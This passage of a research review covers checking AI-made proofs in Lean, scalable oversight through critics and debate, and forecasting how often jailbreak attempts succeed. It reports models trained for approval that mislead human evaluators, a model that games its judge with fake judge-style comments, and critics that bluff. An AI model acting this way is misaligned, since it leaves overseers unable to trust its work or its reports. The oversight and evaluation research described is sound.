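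Ambiguous wording can also make it unclear whether a proof settles a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier experiment in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously settled only four of the problems. One of the others concerned the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several definitions. The agent disproved the conjecture for one definition and proved it for another, and a third version is still open. Checking proofs in Lean ruled out the kind of flawed proof that made up most of the output in Feng and colleagues' study, but it could not show which definition was intended.

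Kallel and El Louadi measured how much a person still has to read to check ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, each with a Lean proof. The proofs fill 20.6 megabytes, and the statements that a person needs to check fill 55.6 kilobytes, about a quarter of one percent as much. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

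Those statements are harder to check than their length suggests, because they contain 218 custom definitions. Someone who knows both the field and Lean has to compare each one with its standard meaning. OpenAI's records list the release as reviewed by AI agents, not human experts. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, since many people have already examined those.

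One of the ten results, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes in operator algebras, was disputed. A critic wrote that the groups in the construction fail a condition the conjecture requires, and a mathematician at OpenAI publicly disagreed. Four weeks later the question was still unsettled, and some participants were asking language models who was right. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with OpenAI's disproof of another Erdős conjecture in May, which led to no such dispute. On the day OpenAI announced it, five mathematicians published a version of the argument that people could read and had checked.

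By their own account, though, Lean should have been able to settle the critic's objection. They report that the formal statement explicitly includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel could not have accepted the proof unless the groups met the condition. The other definitions could still be wrong. Kallel and El Louadi point to one that considers only spaces in the same size class as the group. This restriction looks harmless, because a failure in a larger space would also show up in a smaller space inside it, but seeing that takes some knowledge of the subject.

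They also argue that no tool could ever check whether a formal statement matches an informal question. A program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, and then somebody has to judge whether the second one matches the question. This is a good argument about proof kernels, but it doesn't rule out a language model that reads the original paper and the Lean statement and makes the same informal judgment a person would. Such a model would make mistakes, as human reviewers do, so how much to rely on it depends on its error rates.

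Researchers have begun to measure how often formal statements are wrong. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translated 20 mathematics papers into Lean, including the proofs. Two experts compared each paper with its translation and found that 473 of 494 statements (95.7%) kept the original meaning. Lean also accepted complete proofs of the other 21. All 21 errors were in seven papers. If they had been spread at random, only about a third of the papers would have had no errors, rather than 13 of 20.

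The rate was much worse in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses Lean to check answers to ordinary mathematics problems. A one-person audit of 45 examples suggests that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement was merely that some number greater than 125 equals 129, which Lean can prove without any of the facts in the problem.

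Automatic tests can find some of these faults. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a tool that searches for counterexamples, looks for assumptions that contradict each other, and tries removing each assumption to see if the proof still works. When only counterexamples and contradictions counted as warnings, 45 of 47 were right. But the tests found only 5 to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, and finding those requires reading the original text.

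### Hundreds of results in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released proofs for hundreds of open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI's model had tried. OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and most of the others proved a general statement.

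Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, or 4.6% of the total. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics. The 4.6% figure is a poor estimate of the error rate because readers had had only four days to find errors.

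About 216 results had no complete Lean proof. Grading them at the rate of First Proof's referees would take nearly 300 expert-days, and perhaps more, since First Proof chooses problems with short solutions. The formalized results need less reading, but someone still has to check their statements.

An argument from 1979 bears on whether formal proofs can replace that reading. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis wrote that a theorem becomes trustworthy through a social process, as people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. They argued that formal verifications of computer programs would never go through this process because they are too long and tedious to read. Kallel and El Louadi reject the conclusion that mechanical checking is therefore futile, but they agree that an unread proof does little to convince anyone.

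Mathematicians have read some of the new proofs. OpenAI's release on October 6 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Bloom studied GPT-6 Astra's solution to the 1931 Erdős problem and rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) because that seemed more natural.

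These examples are evidence that people can digest machine-made proofs, but both concern famous problems that specialists were eager to read about. It is less clear who will read the hundreds of other machine-made results. A Lean proof matters more for those, because without one, a result that nobody reads has had no independent check.

### Chosen problems, missing failures and human help

The best-known results of 2026 are a poor guide to how often AI systems succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in a lecture that "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's August release didn't say how many problems its model had tried and failed to solve. The October release gave a rough total, which puts the success rate at about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell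 how much guidance the model had on the others.

People helped with several of the results. The rules for First Proof's first batch prohibited human mathematical input, but Scientific American reported that several submissions seemed to come from week-long conversations that mathematicians had checked. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's admission that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also a collaboration. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Human help doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but it does affect what we can infer from the proof about the model's own ability to find one.

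The controlled tests fix the list of problems in advance, report every failure and allow no human help. Their results still depend heavily on the choice of problems. First Proof's problems all have a short proof that someone has already found, while FrontierMath Erdős consists of problems that no one had managed to solve. GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of the first set and 3% of the second within a few weeks of each other.

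For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers to get a more typical sample. They gave the conjectures to three OpenAI models in turn, passing on only those the previous model had left unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, at a typical cost of less than two dollars per attempt. A new instance of the same model then reviewed each proposed result and approved 84% of them.

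No experts checked these answers, and a model may repeat its mistakes when it reviews its own work. Some of the counterexamples also relied on careless wording. One model used a single-vertex graph to refute a conjecture about graphs, and labelled it a "literal counterexample". Whoever posed the conjecture probably assumed that such a case didn't count.

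## Human judges and the case for scalable oversight

Mathematicians can use Lean to check a proof, but no such program exists for a security review, a medical opinion or a plan for making an AI system safe. People judge that kind of work themselves, usually in much less time than it took to produce. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that people can keep doing this as AI systems become more capable, provided that other AI systems help them.

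### The argument that judging is easier than doing

Leike starts from the claim that evaluating work is easier than generating it in most fields. If so, a person with an AI assistant can judge the work of a system about as capable as the assistant, and developers can use those judgments to train the system. Under this method, people discard any work they can't evaluate rigorously. The method doesn't have to work for every task, because Leike wanted a system that could do alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) better than people can and would then help with the rest of the problem.

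Leike supports the main claim with examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play. Buyers can compare phones they couldn't build, and companies assess employees in a fraction of the time the employees spend working. The example closest to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about twelve to review, yet two committees reviewing the same paper agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept it.

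That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. With the same acceptance rate and 77% agreement, each committee would reject almost half of the papers that the other accepted. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because both committees may overlook the same flaw. Leike concedes that the figure concerns getting a paper into NeurIPS, which may be a different task from advancing science.

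Leike also gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Most buyers of nutritional supplements have no laboratory to test them in, and low-quality products often flood the market.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent a diet in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Checking can be easier if somebody writes an answer key or a good set of tests in advance. Wei also claims that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working, but a layperson can see only that the photos load, not whether the site leaks passwords.

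### How an assistant is supposed to help

A language model that writes a whole code base may leave subtle bugs that a reviewer would never find. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) suggests having another model look for them. If that model points to a line of code and an input that makes it fail, the reviewer only has to check that claim.

Leike extends the idea to a series of levels. Level one contains the tasks that people can judge reliably by themselves. Level two contains the tasks they can judge with help from an assistant whose own work is on level one. For example, the assistant might report a bug that people can confirm. If demonstrating the bug takes a complicated test case, people may need another assistant to find errors in the test case, which moves the original task up to level three.

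This scheme depends on the assistant finding nearly all the flaws, because a reviewer can confirm a reported bug but can't rule out others. People also have to know which level a task is on. Leike worries that a capable system might identify a task's level more accurately than its supervisors can, and act without regard for what they want on tasks they can't judge.

Leike recommends planting flaws to measure whether an assistant helps reviewers. Researchers take a real answer, make it worse in a known way, and show each reviewer either the original or the altered version, with or without the assistant. They can then count how often reviewers find the planted flaw. In an early study, model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Leike warns that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

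### The halting problem as a counterexample

Judging an answer can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that is certain to halt, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

The comparison with P and NP doesn't establish the general claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one, because it covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check and doesn't show how much real work resembles them.

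One reply is that the halting example compares two different jobs. The programmer can choose an easy program, while the checker has to handle every program, including borderline and deliberately confusing ones. An overseer can usually avoid the hard cases. If a manager asks for a program that halts and gets one whose behavior depends on an unsolved problem, the manager can ask for a simpler one. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring more precisely.

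An adversary is harder to handle, because it could write a program that seems to run forever but eventually halts. Defenders of the reply expect assistants to help here too, because even if a hidden trick is very hard to find, it should be easy to confirm once someone points it out.

The disagreement is largely about whether people can recognize most serious flaws once someone explains them. A critic can demonstrate that a plan has a particular flaw, but no single demonstration can establish that it has none, and a critic who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. Flaws that people can't recognize even after an explanation will also rarely be recorded, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

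### What it costs to reject unclear work

Rejecting unclear work means losing some good work. Suppose a model writes fast code that relies on a certain number being prime. The model is always right about such numbers but can't give any evidence. Leike acknowledges in a 2022 essay that its supervisors would have to reject the code, just as they would if the model were trying to sneak in a bug. He expects this loss to be tolerable for alignment research, which doesn't have to compete in a market. The loss could be much larger in medicine, where an AI system might predict human biology well enough to design a useful drug but be unable to explain why the drug is safe. Trials wouldn't reveal very slow side effects, so a strict overseer would have to reject the drug.

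The checker formulas show when rejection makes the accepted work more reliable. In the table, half of a model's drafts are correct. The reviewer first accepts whatever looks right, then also rejects everything unclear. All figures except the last column are percentages.

| Reviewer's rule | Correct drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Precision | Drafts read per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
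| Accept what looks right | 90 | 30 | 75 | 1.7 |
| Reject unclear drafts too, when most wrong drafts are unclear | 45 | 5 | 90 | 4.0 |
| Reject unclear drafts too, when the convincing wrong drafts are all clear | 45 | 30 | 60 | 2.7 |

Rejecting unclear drafts helps in the second row because they are more often wrong. In the third row, it removes only correct drafts and makes the accepted ones less reliable. A developer who uses this rule to train a model rewards clear drafts whether or not they are right, and so risks creating the situation in the third row.

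Some questions also can't be replaced with easier ones. A company can ask for a different program, but if it needs to know whether a particular model is safe, an answer about another model isn't enough. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses a case in which developers need a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that their next AI agent is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Making this estimate involves tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The developers can't substitute a clearer question, though they can decide not to use the agent.

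### Whether training for approval creates an adversary

If only adversaries are hard to check, it matters whether ordinary training can produce a model that acts like one. Training can do this even if the model has no wish to deceive, because repeatedly selecting the answers judges prefer can teach it to give the kinds of wrong answers they mistakenly approve.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged answers the model gave to 250 questions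 before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

Wen and colleagues trained two reading models, one using a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on two or three simple tests. It matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another.

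Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 points but barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The last two columns give the largest factor by which approval could raise the odds that an answer is correct, assuming evaluators accepted every correct answer.

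| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) | Odds multiplier before | Odds multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

After training, people who had read the arguments accepted more than half of the wrong answers on the reading questions, worse than if they had tossed a coin.

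Carelessness doesn't explain the change. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote more varied tests for them. That model wrote longer, more complicated functions, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often.

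Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models were more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward was probably the main cause of the misleading answers. They also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model trained for approval.

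The models were small, and the evaluators had little time. People with more time or expertise might be harder to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. Training on feedback raised the share of responses with top ratings to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

A model trained for approval can therefore act much like an adversary. This problem is more serious the more often the judges, or the reward model that imitates them, approve wrong work.

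### When the overseer's mistakes are the limit

The precision limit on fallible checkers applies to people too. If 20% of a model's answers are correct, and people accept 90% of those but also 65% of the wrong ones, about 26% of the answers they accept are correct, however many answers the model gives.

A stronger model makes accepted answers more reliable only if the odds that it is right grow faster than the share of its mistakes that people accept. If that share rises from 41% to 65%, as in the first reading experiment, a model that was right half the time would have to be right 61% of the time to keep accepted answers as reliable as before. Halving the share of mistakes that the overseer accepts improves reliability as much as doubling the odds that the model is right.

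Experts can have high false positive rates too. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and experts marked the errors. They tested how well a single clinician and language models could tell correct solutions from flawed ones on medical questions chosen to be hard for models. The clinician's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of correct solutions accepted, was 0.55, and the best model's was 0.94. Accepting every solution would have scored 0.44.

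That gap doesn't appear in every field. Three clinicians voting on individual sentences about surgery did about as well as the best model, and an expert in Lojban did slightly better than it. The true labels for the medical questions came from several clinicians, so a panel would probably have done better on those questions too.

Finding the flaw is harder than noticing that something is wrong. The clinician correctly described the error in 34% of the flawed medical solutions, compared with 80% for the best model. In one programming test, each argument had the right conclusion about whether a program worked but bad reasoning. Human programmers identified the problem in 26% of these arguments, and the best model did so in 40%. These figures are less certain because another model decided whether each description of a flaw matched the expert's. The pattern still matters for oversight, because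 a reviewer who rejects bad work for the wrong reason may be relying on a cue that won't appear in a later model's work.

### Smaller pieces and outside criticism

An overseer can lower the false positive rate by checking work in parts. Suppose a reviewer who reads a whole report accepts 90% of sound reports and 50% of flawed ones. Split into twenty parts, the report passes only if every part does. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of sound parts and misses a flawed part 20% of the time, then

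sound reports accepted = 0.98^20 = 67%

reports with one flawed part accepted = 0.2 × 0.98^19 = 14%

Acceptance now multiplies the odds that a report is sound by 4.9 instead of 1.8, but a third of the sound reports are rejected. The block-by-block proof checks by Barkallah and colleagues, described earlier, are evidence that this approach can work with model judges. It works less well when the flaw isn't in any one part, for example when the report omits an important risk.

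A critic can also direct the overseer's attention to a likely flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), which found that model critics helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models. The critics also reported problems that weren't there. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but that these models were also better critics.

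Elasky and colleagues used models as judges to measure how a critic affects the false positive rate. One model answered programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its answer. A critic, which could agree or disagree, then gave its own assessment, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often it rejected correct answers. In the other two, the critic made no clear difference.

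The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five combinations. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so one independent critique may be enough when the critic isn't being trained.

Cutting the false positive rate by ten points can still leave many errors among the answers a judge accepts. Suppose a tenth of the answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. If the false positive rate falls from 30% to 20%, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 25% to 33%.

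### Debate with human judges

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or weaker model judges. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If so, the system with the correct answer should have an advantage even when neither system is trustworthy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran one of the largest early tests of debate. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated questions about science-fiction stories that the human judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for an answer that was right half the time.

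Judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. Earlier readers with access to the text reached 89% on similar questions. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive, mainly through best-of-n sampling, which kept the argument that another model rated most convincing. Greater persuasiveness lowered model judges' accuracy when they heard a single adviser but raised it when they heard two debaters. However, the debaters' main advantage was access to the text, and the verified quotations kept them from inventing a different story.

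The results are less consistent when the judge can already see everything relevant. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used model judges for tasks including mathematics, programming and logic. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues describe the study's gains from debate over a single adviser as smaller than those in the hidden-text experiments.

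Newer experiments test people on subjects where they may already hold false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that debate raised human accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged statements about little-known technologies. About half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Judges in the debate group chose between two specific statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. For judges who talked to a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

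This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The percentages correspond to about 92 judges in the debate experiment, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. That group also started ten points below the single-adviser group, which left it more room to improve.

Combining judges seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss a debate before giving a final verdict did not help. In groups of copies of one model, discussion mostly moved judges toward the majority, and lone dissenters abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

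### What confident verdicts are worth

Human judges can also abstain when they are unsure. In the hidden-text debates, Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence. Accuracy rose to 94%, and 65% of the questions still had a verdict. With the unfamiliar technologies, Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 85% confidence, which raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts.

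Letting judges abstain when they are unsure works only if they tend to be more confident when they are right. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues found that training a model for approval made people more likely to accept its wrong answers with complete confidence, and a confidence threshold would let those answers through.

### Training the critic as well

If training for approval teaches a model to exploit its judge, training a critic alongside it might help. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They rewarded a Gemini model for the number of favorable verdicts it received, out of eight, from a weaker, fixed model judge. They used the true answers only to measure the results.

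Without a critic, the model's reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to add comments to its solutions that looked as if the judge had written them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

In the version with a critic, the same model also learned to criticize solutions. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so each gained from the other's mistakes. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training to avoid a decline.

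The critic exploited the judge too. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again.

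Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit its judge unless developers restrict the critic. When they rewarded critics for persuading the judge of the truth, the critics learned to do this only slowly, though they could learn to recognize correct solutions themselves. Getting a weak judge to accept a true criticism may therefore be harder than producing one.

### How large a gap oversight can bridge

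A method that helps with today's models may fail when the system is much stronger than its overseer. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this with Elo ratings, which measure skill from wins and losses. In the standard formula, which Khan and colleagues also use, the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

so a gap of 200 points gives the weaker player a 24% chance and a gap of 400 points a 9% chance. Engels and colleagues compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, finding backdoors in code, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

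Formal checks are the main exception, and Leike used theorem proving as an example of AI help that people could use safely. But formal checks cover only the part of alignment research that people can state as mathematics.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* calls human thought a "comparatively underpowered" way to evaluate research that depends on concepts and judgment. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reports that his colleagues spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard tasks without clear criteria, but made little progress. They don't know why, but their best guess is that the tasks for which they have reliable labels don't benefit from careful reasoning.

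Leike still expects people to be able to read and understand the work of an AI researcher of roughly human ability. Where judgment is the problem, he suggests letting models try many ideas, then picking out the interesting results and repeating those experiments many times. Repetition would remove results that came from chance, but not those that came from a mistake in the experiment's design or the model's conclusions if every repetition contains the same mistake.

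Leike also argues in both the 2022 essay and the 2023 talk that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers couldn't convince one another of good ideas. This is a good reason to think people can judge research by other people, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge research from a model whose training rewarded it for convincing them.

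## Estimating what an attacker could reach with many attempts

An attacker who samples many answers from a model has the same problem as an overseer, because a correct answer is of little use to someone who can't tell it from the wrong ones. A safety evaluation could report the model's accuracy on one try, its coverage over many tries, or the accuracy of the answer a realistic attacker would choose, and these numbers can differ greatly.

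Suppose each answer to a harmful request has a 2% chance of being correct (p = 0.02), and the attacker draws 100 answers. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 - 0.98^100, or 87%, which is also the chance that an attacker with a perfect checker succeeds. If the attacker's checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, it will accept on average about 1.6 correct answers and 4.9 wrong ones. The answer they pick is correct at most 25% of the time, by the precision limit derived earlier. An attacker who can't check answers has to pick at random and succeeds 2% of the time, the same as with a single try.

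An attacker targeting a computer system can often run the model's program and see whether it works, so coverage is the right estimate. An attacker who gets instructions for a laboratory procedure may need equipment and years of training to find out whether the instructions are correct. Coverage overstates the danger here, because the evaluator identified the correct answer with an answer key that the attacker doesn't have. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, malicious actors differ in computing power, technical skill and the expertise needed to assess a model's output.

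Anyone trying to jailbreak a model can see whether it has refused, but it may take an expert to see whether its answer is correct. Suppose a model complies with a request in 1% of attempts, and half of the answers it then gives are correct. A thousand attempts will produce about ten answers, and at least one of them is almost certainly correct. But an attacker who can't tell which answers are correct will still pick a wrong one half the time.

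### What a failed trial costs

The 25% figure applies to an attacker who acts on one answer and then stops. An attacker who can run several real trials can try the accepted answers one by one until one succeeds. The table shows the chance of success, in percent, for the same 100 answers.

| Real trials the attacker can afford | No checker | Checker with TPR 80% and FPR 5% | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
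| 1 | 2 | 25 | 87 |
| 3 | 6 | 56 | 87 |
| 10 | 18 | 80 | 87 |
| 100 | 87 | 80 | 87 |

With 100 trials, the attacker does slightly better without the fallible checker, because the checker sometimes rejects every correct answer. With three trials, the same checker makes success about nine times as likely. Even a poor checker is therefore useful to an attacker who can't afford many trials, and the model itself may be able to do the checking.

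If a trial costs c, success is worth v to the attacker, and the next trial succeeds with probability q, then another trial is worth making only if

q × v > c

Without a checker, q is 2%, so success has to be worth more than 50 times the resources a trial uses, compared with only about four times with the fallible checker. On average, an attacker fails 49 times before succeeding without a checker and about three times with the fallible one. The 49 failures hardly matter if a trial means running a program for a second, but if each trial takes two weeks in a laboratory, they take almost two years, while three failures take six weeks.

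Failed trials can also expose the attacker. If each failure does so with probability d, and the supply of answers is unlimited, then

chance of success before exposure = q / (q + (1 - q) × d)

For d = 10%, this is 17% without a checker and 77% with the fallible one. An evaluation that reports only coverage leaves out all these differences.

### Forecasting from a small number of tries

The chance of getting at least one harmful answer rises with the number of attempts, and an evaluator can rarely make as many attempts as a determined attacker. If 100 attempts all fail, the success rate per attempt could be anywhere from zero to about 3%, because a 3% rate would still produce 100 failures in a row about 5% of the time. An evaluator making 100 attempts would most likely see no successes whether the rate was 0.3% or 0.001%, but an attacker making a thousand attempts would succeed at least once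 95% of the time at the higher rate and 1% of the time at the lower one.

Results on other requests can narrow this range. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates across a set of harmful requests follow a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. They can then treat zero successes in 100 tries as evidence that a request's success rate is low, rather than proof that it is zero.

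The smaller α is, the more requests have success rates close to zero. The share of requests that still resist after N tries shrinks roughly as N^(-α), which is the power law described earlier for coverage. A forecast for N tries therefore needs only α and the share that resisted the first n tries:

share that succeeds within N tries = 1 - (share that resisted n tries) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 40% of requests resist 100 tries. If α is 0.3, about 20% will resist 1,000 tries, and an attacker will need about 100,000 tries to succeed on 95% of requests. If α is 0.6, only 10% will resist 1,000 tries, and the attacker will need about 3,200 to reach 95%. Feng and Liu's group writes at one point that risk grows quickly when α is small, but under their formula it grows slowly.

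They tested the beta method on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack, two models and two automatic judges. From 100 tries per request, they forecast the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The average error was 12.04 points when they put each request's observed success rate straight into the coverage formula. That simpler method gives forecasts that are too low because it treats a request that has never succeeded as one that never will. The beta method's forecasts were also too low in nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. At worst, it forecast 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

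Comparing attacks by their success rate on one try can be misleading. In the same experiments, one attack against GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on the first try but more often within fifteen tries.

Kazdan and colleagues use the same kind of fit and recommend spending more attempts on the hardest requests. A long run of attempts will almost certainly succeed whether p is 25% or 75%, so an evaluator gains little by telling such requests apart. In simulations with many easy problems and a few very hard ones, concentrating attempts on the hard ones made forecasts much more accurate than dividing them equally. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to separate this benefit from that of the better fit.

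A beta distribution gives every request a success rate above zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. If a model can never fulfil some of the requests, the method will eventually overestimate the risk. The main tests covered only a tenfold extrapolation, and they don't show how an attacker who learns from each refusal would do.

### Rare behavior across many users

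Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study a different kind of repetition, in which a model receives a huge number of different queries. Each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the behavior in question. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the risk comes from the few largest. Let p_n be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

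-log p_n = A × n^(-k)

They estimate A and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, then use the formula for larger n. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. With base-10 logarithms, -log p_n falls from 4 to 3, so under the formula each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75. The next two values are 2.25 and 1.69, so about one query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability above 0.6%, and about one in 100,000 should have one above 2%.

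Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. From tests with 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of using the top ten.

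In most of these tests, the behavior was producing one fixed harmful sentence. Researchers can calculate the probability of that sentence in a single pass through the model, but this leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword, and the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

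Small probabilities add up across a large deployment. If 500,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a behavior, the chance that it happens at least once is 99%. This probability is the right measure of risk if the behavior does harm as soon as it occurs, as when an AI agent copies itself to an outside server. It is a less useful measure for dangerous information, because the user who receives a correct answer may be unable to tell that it is correct.

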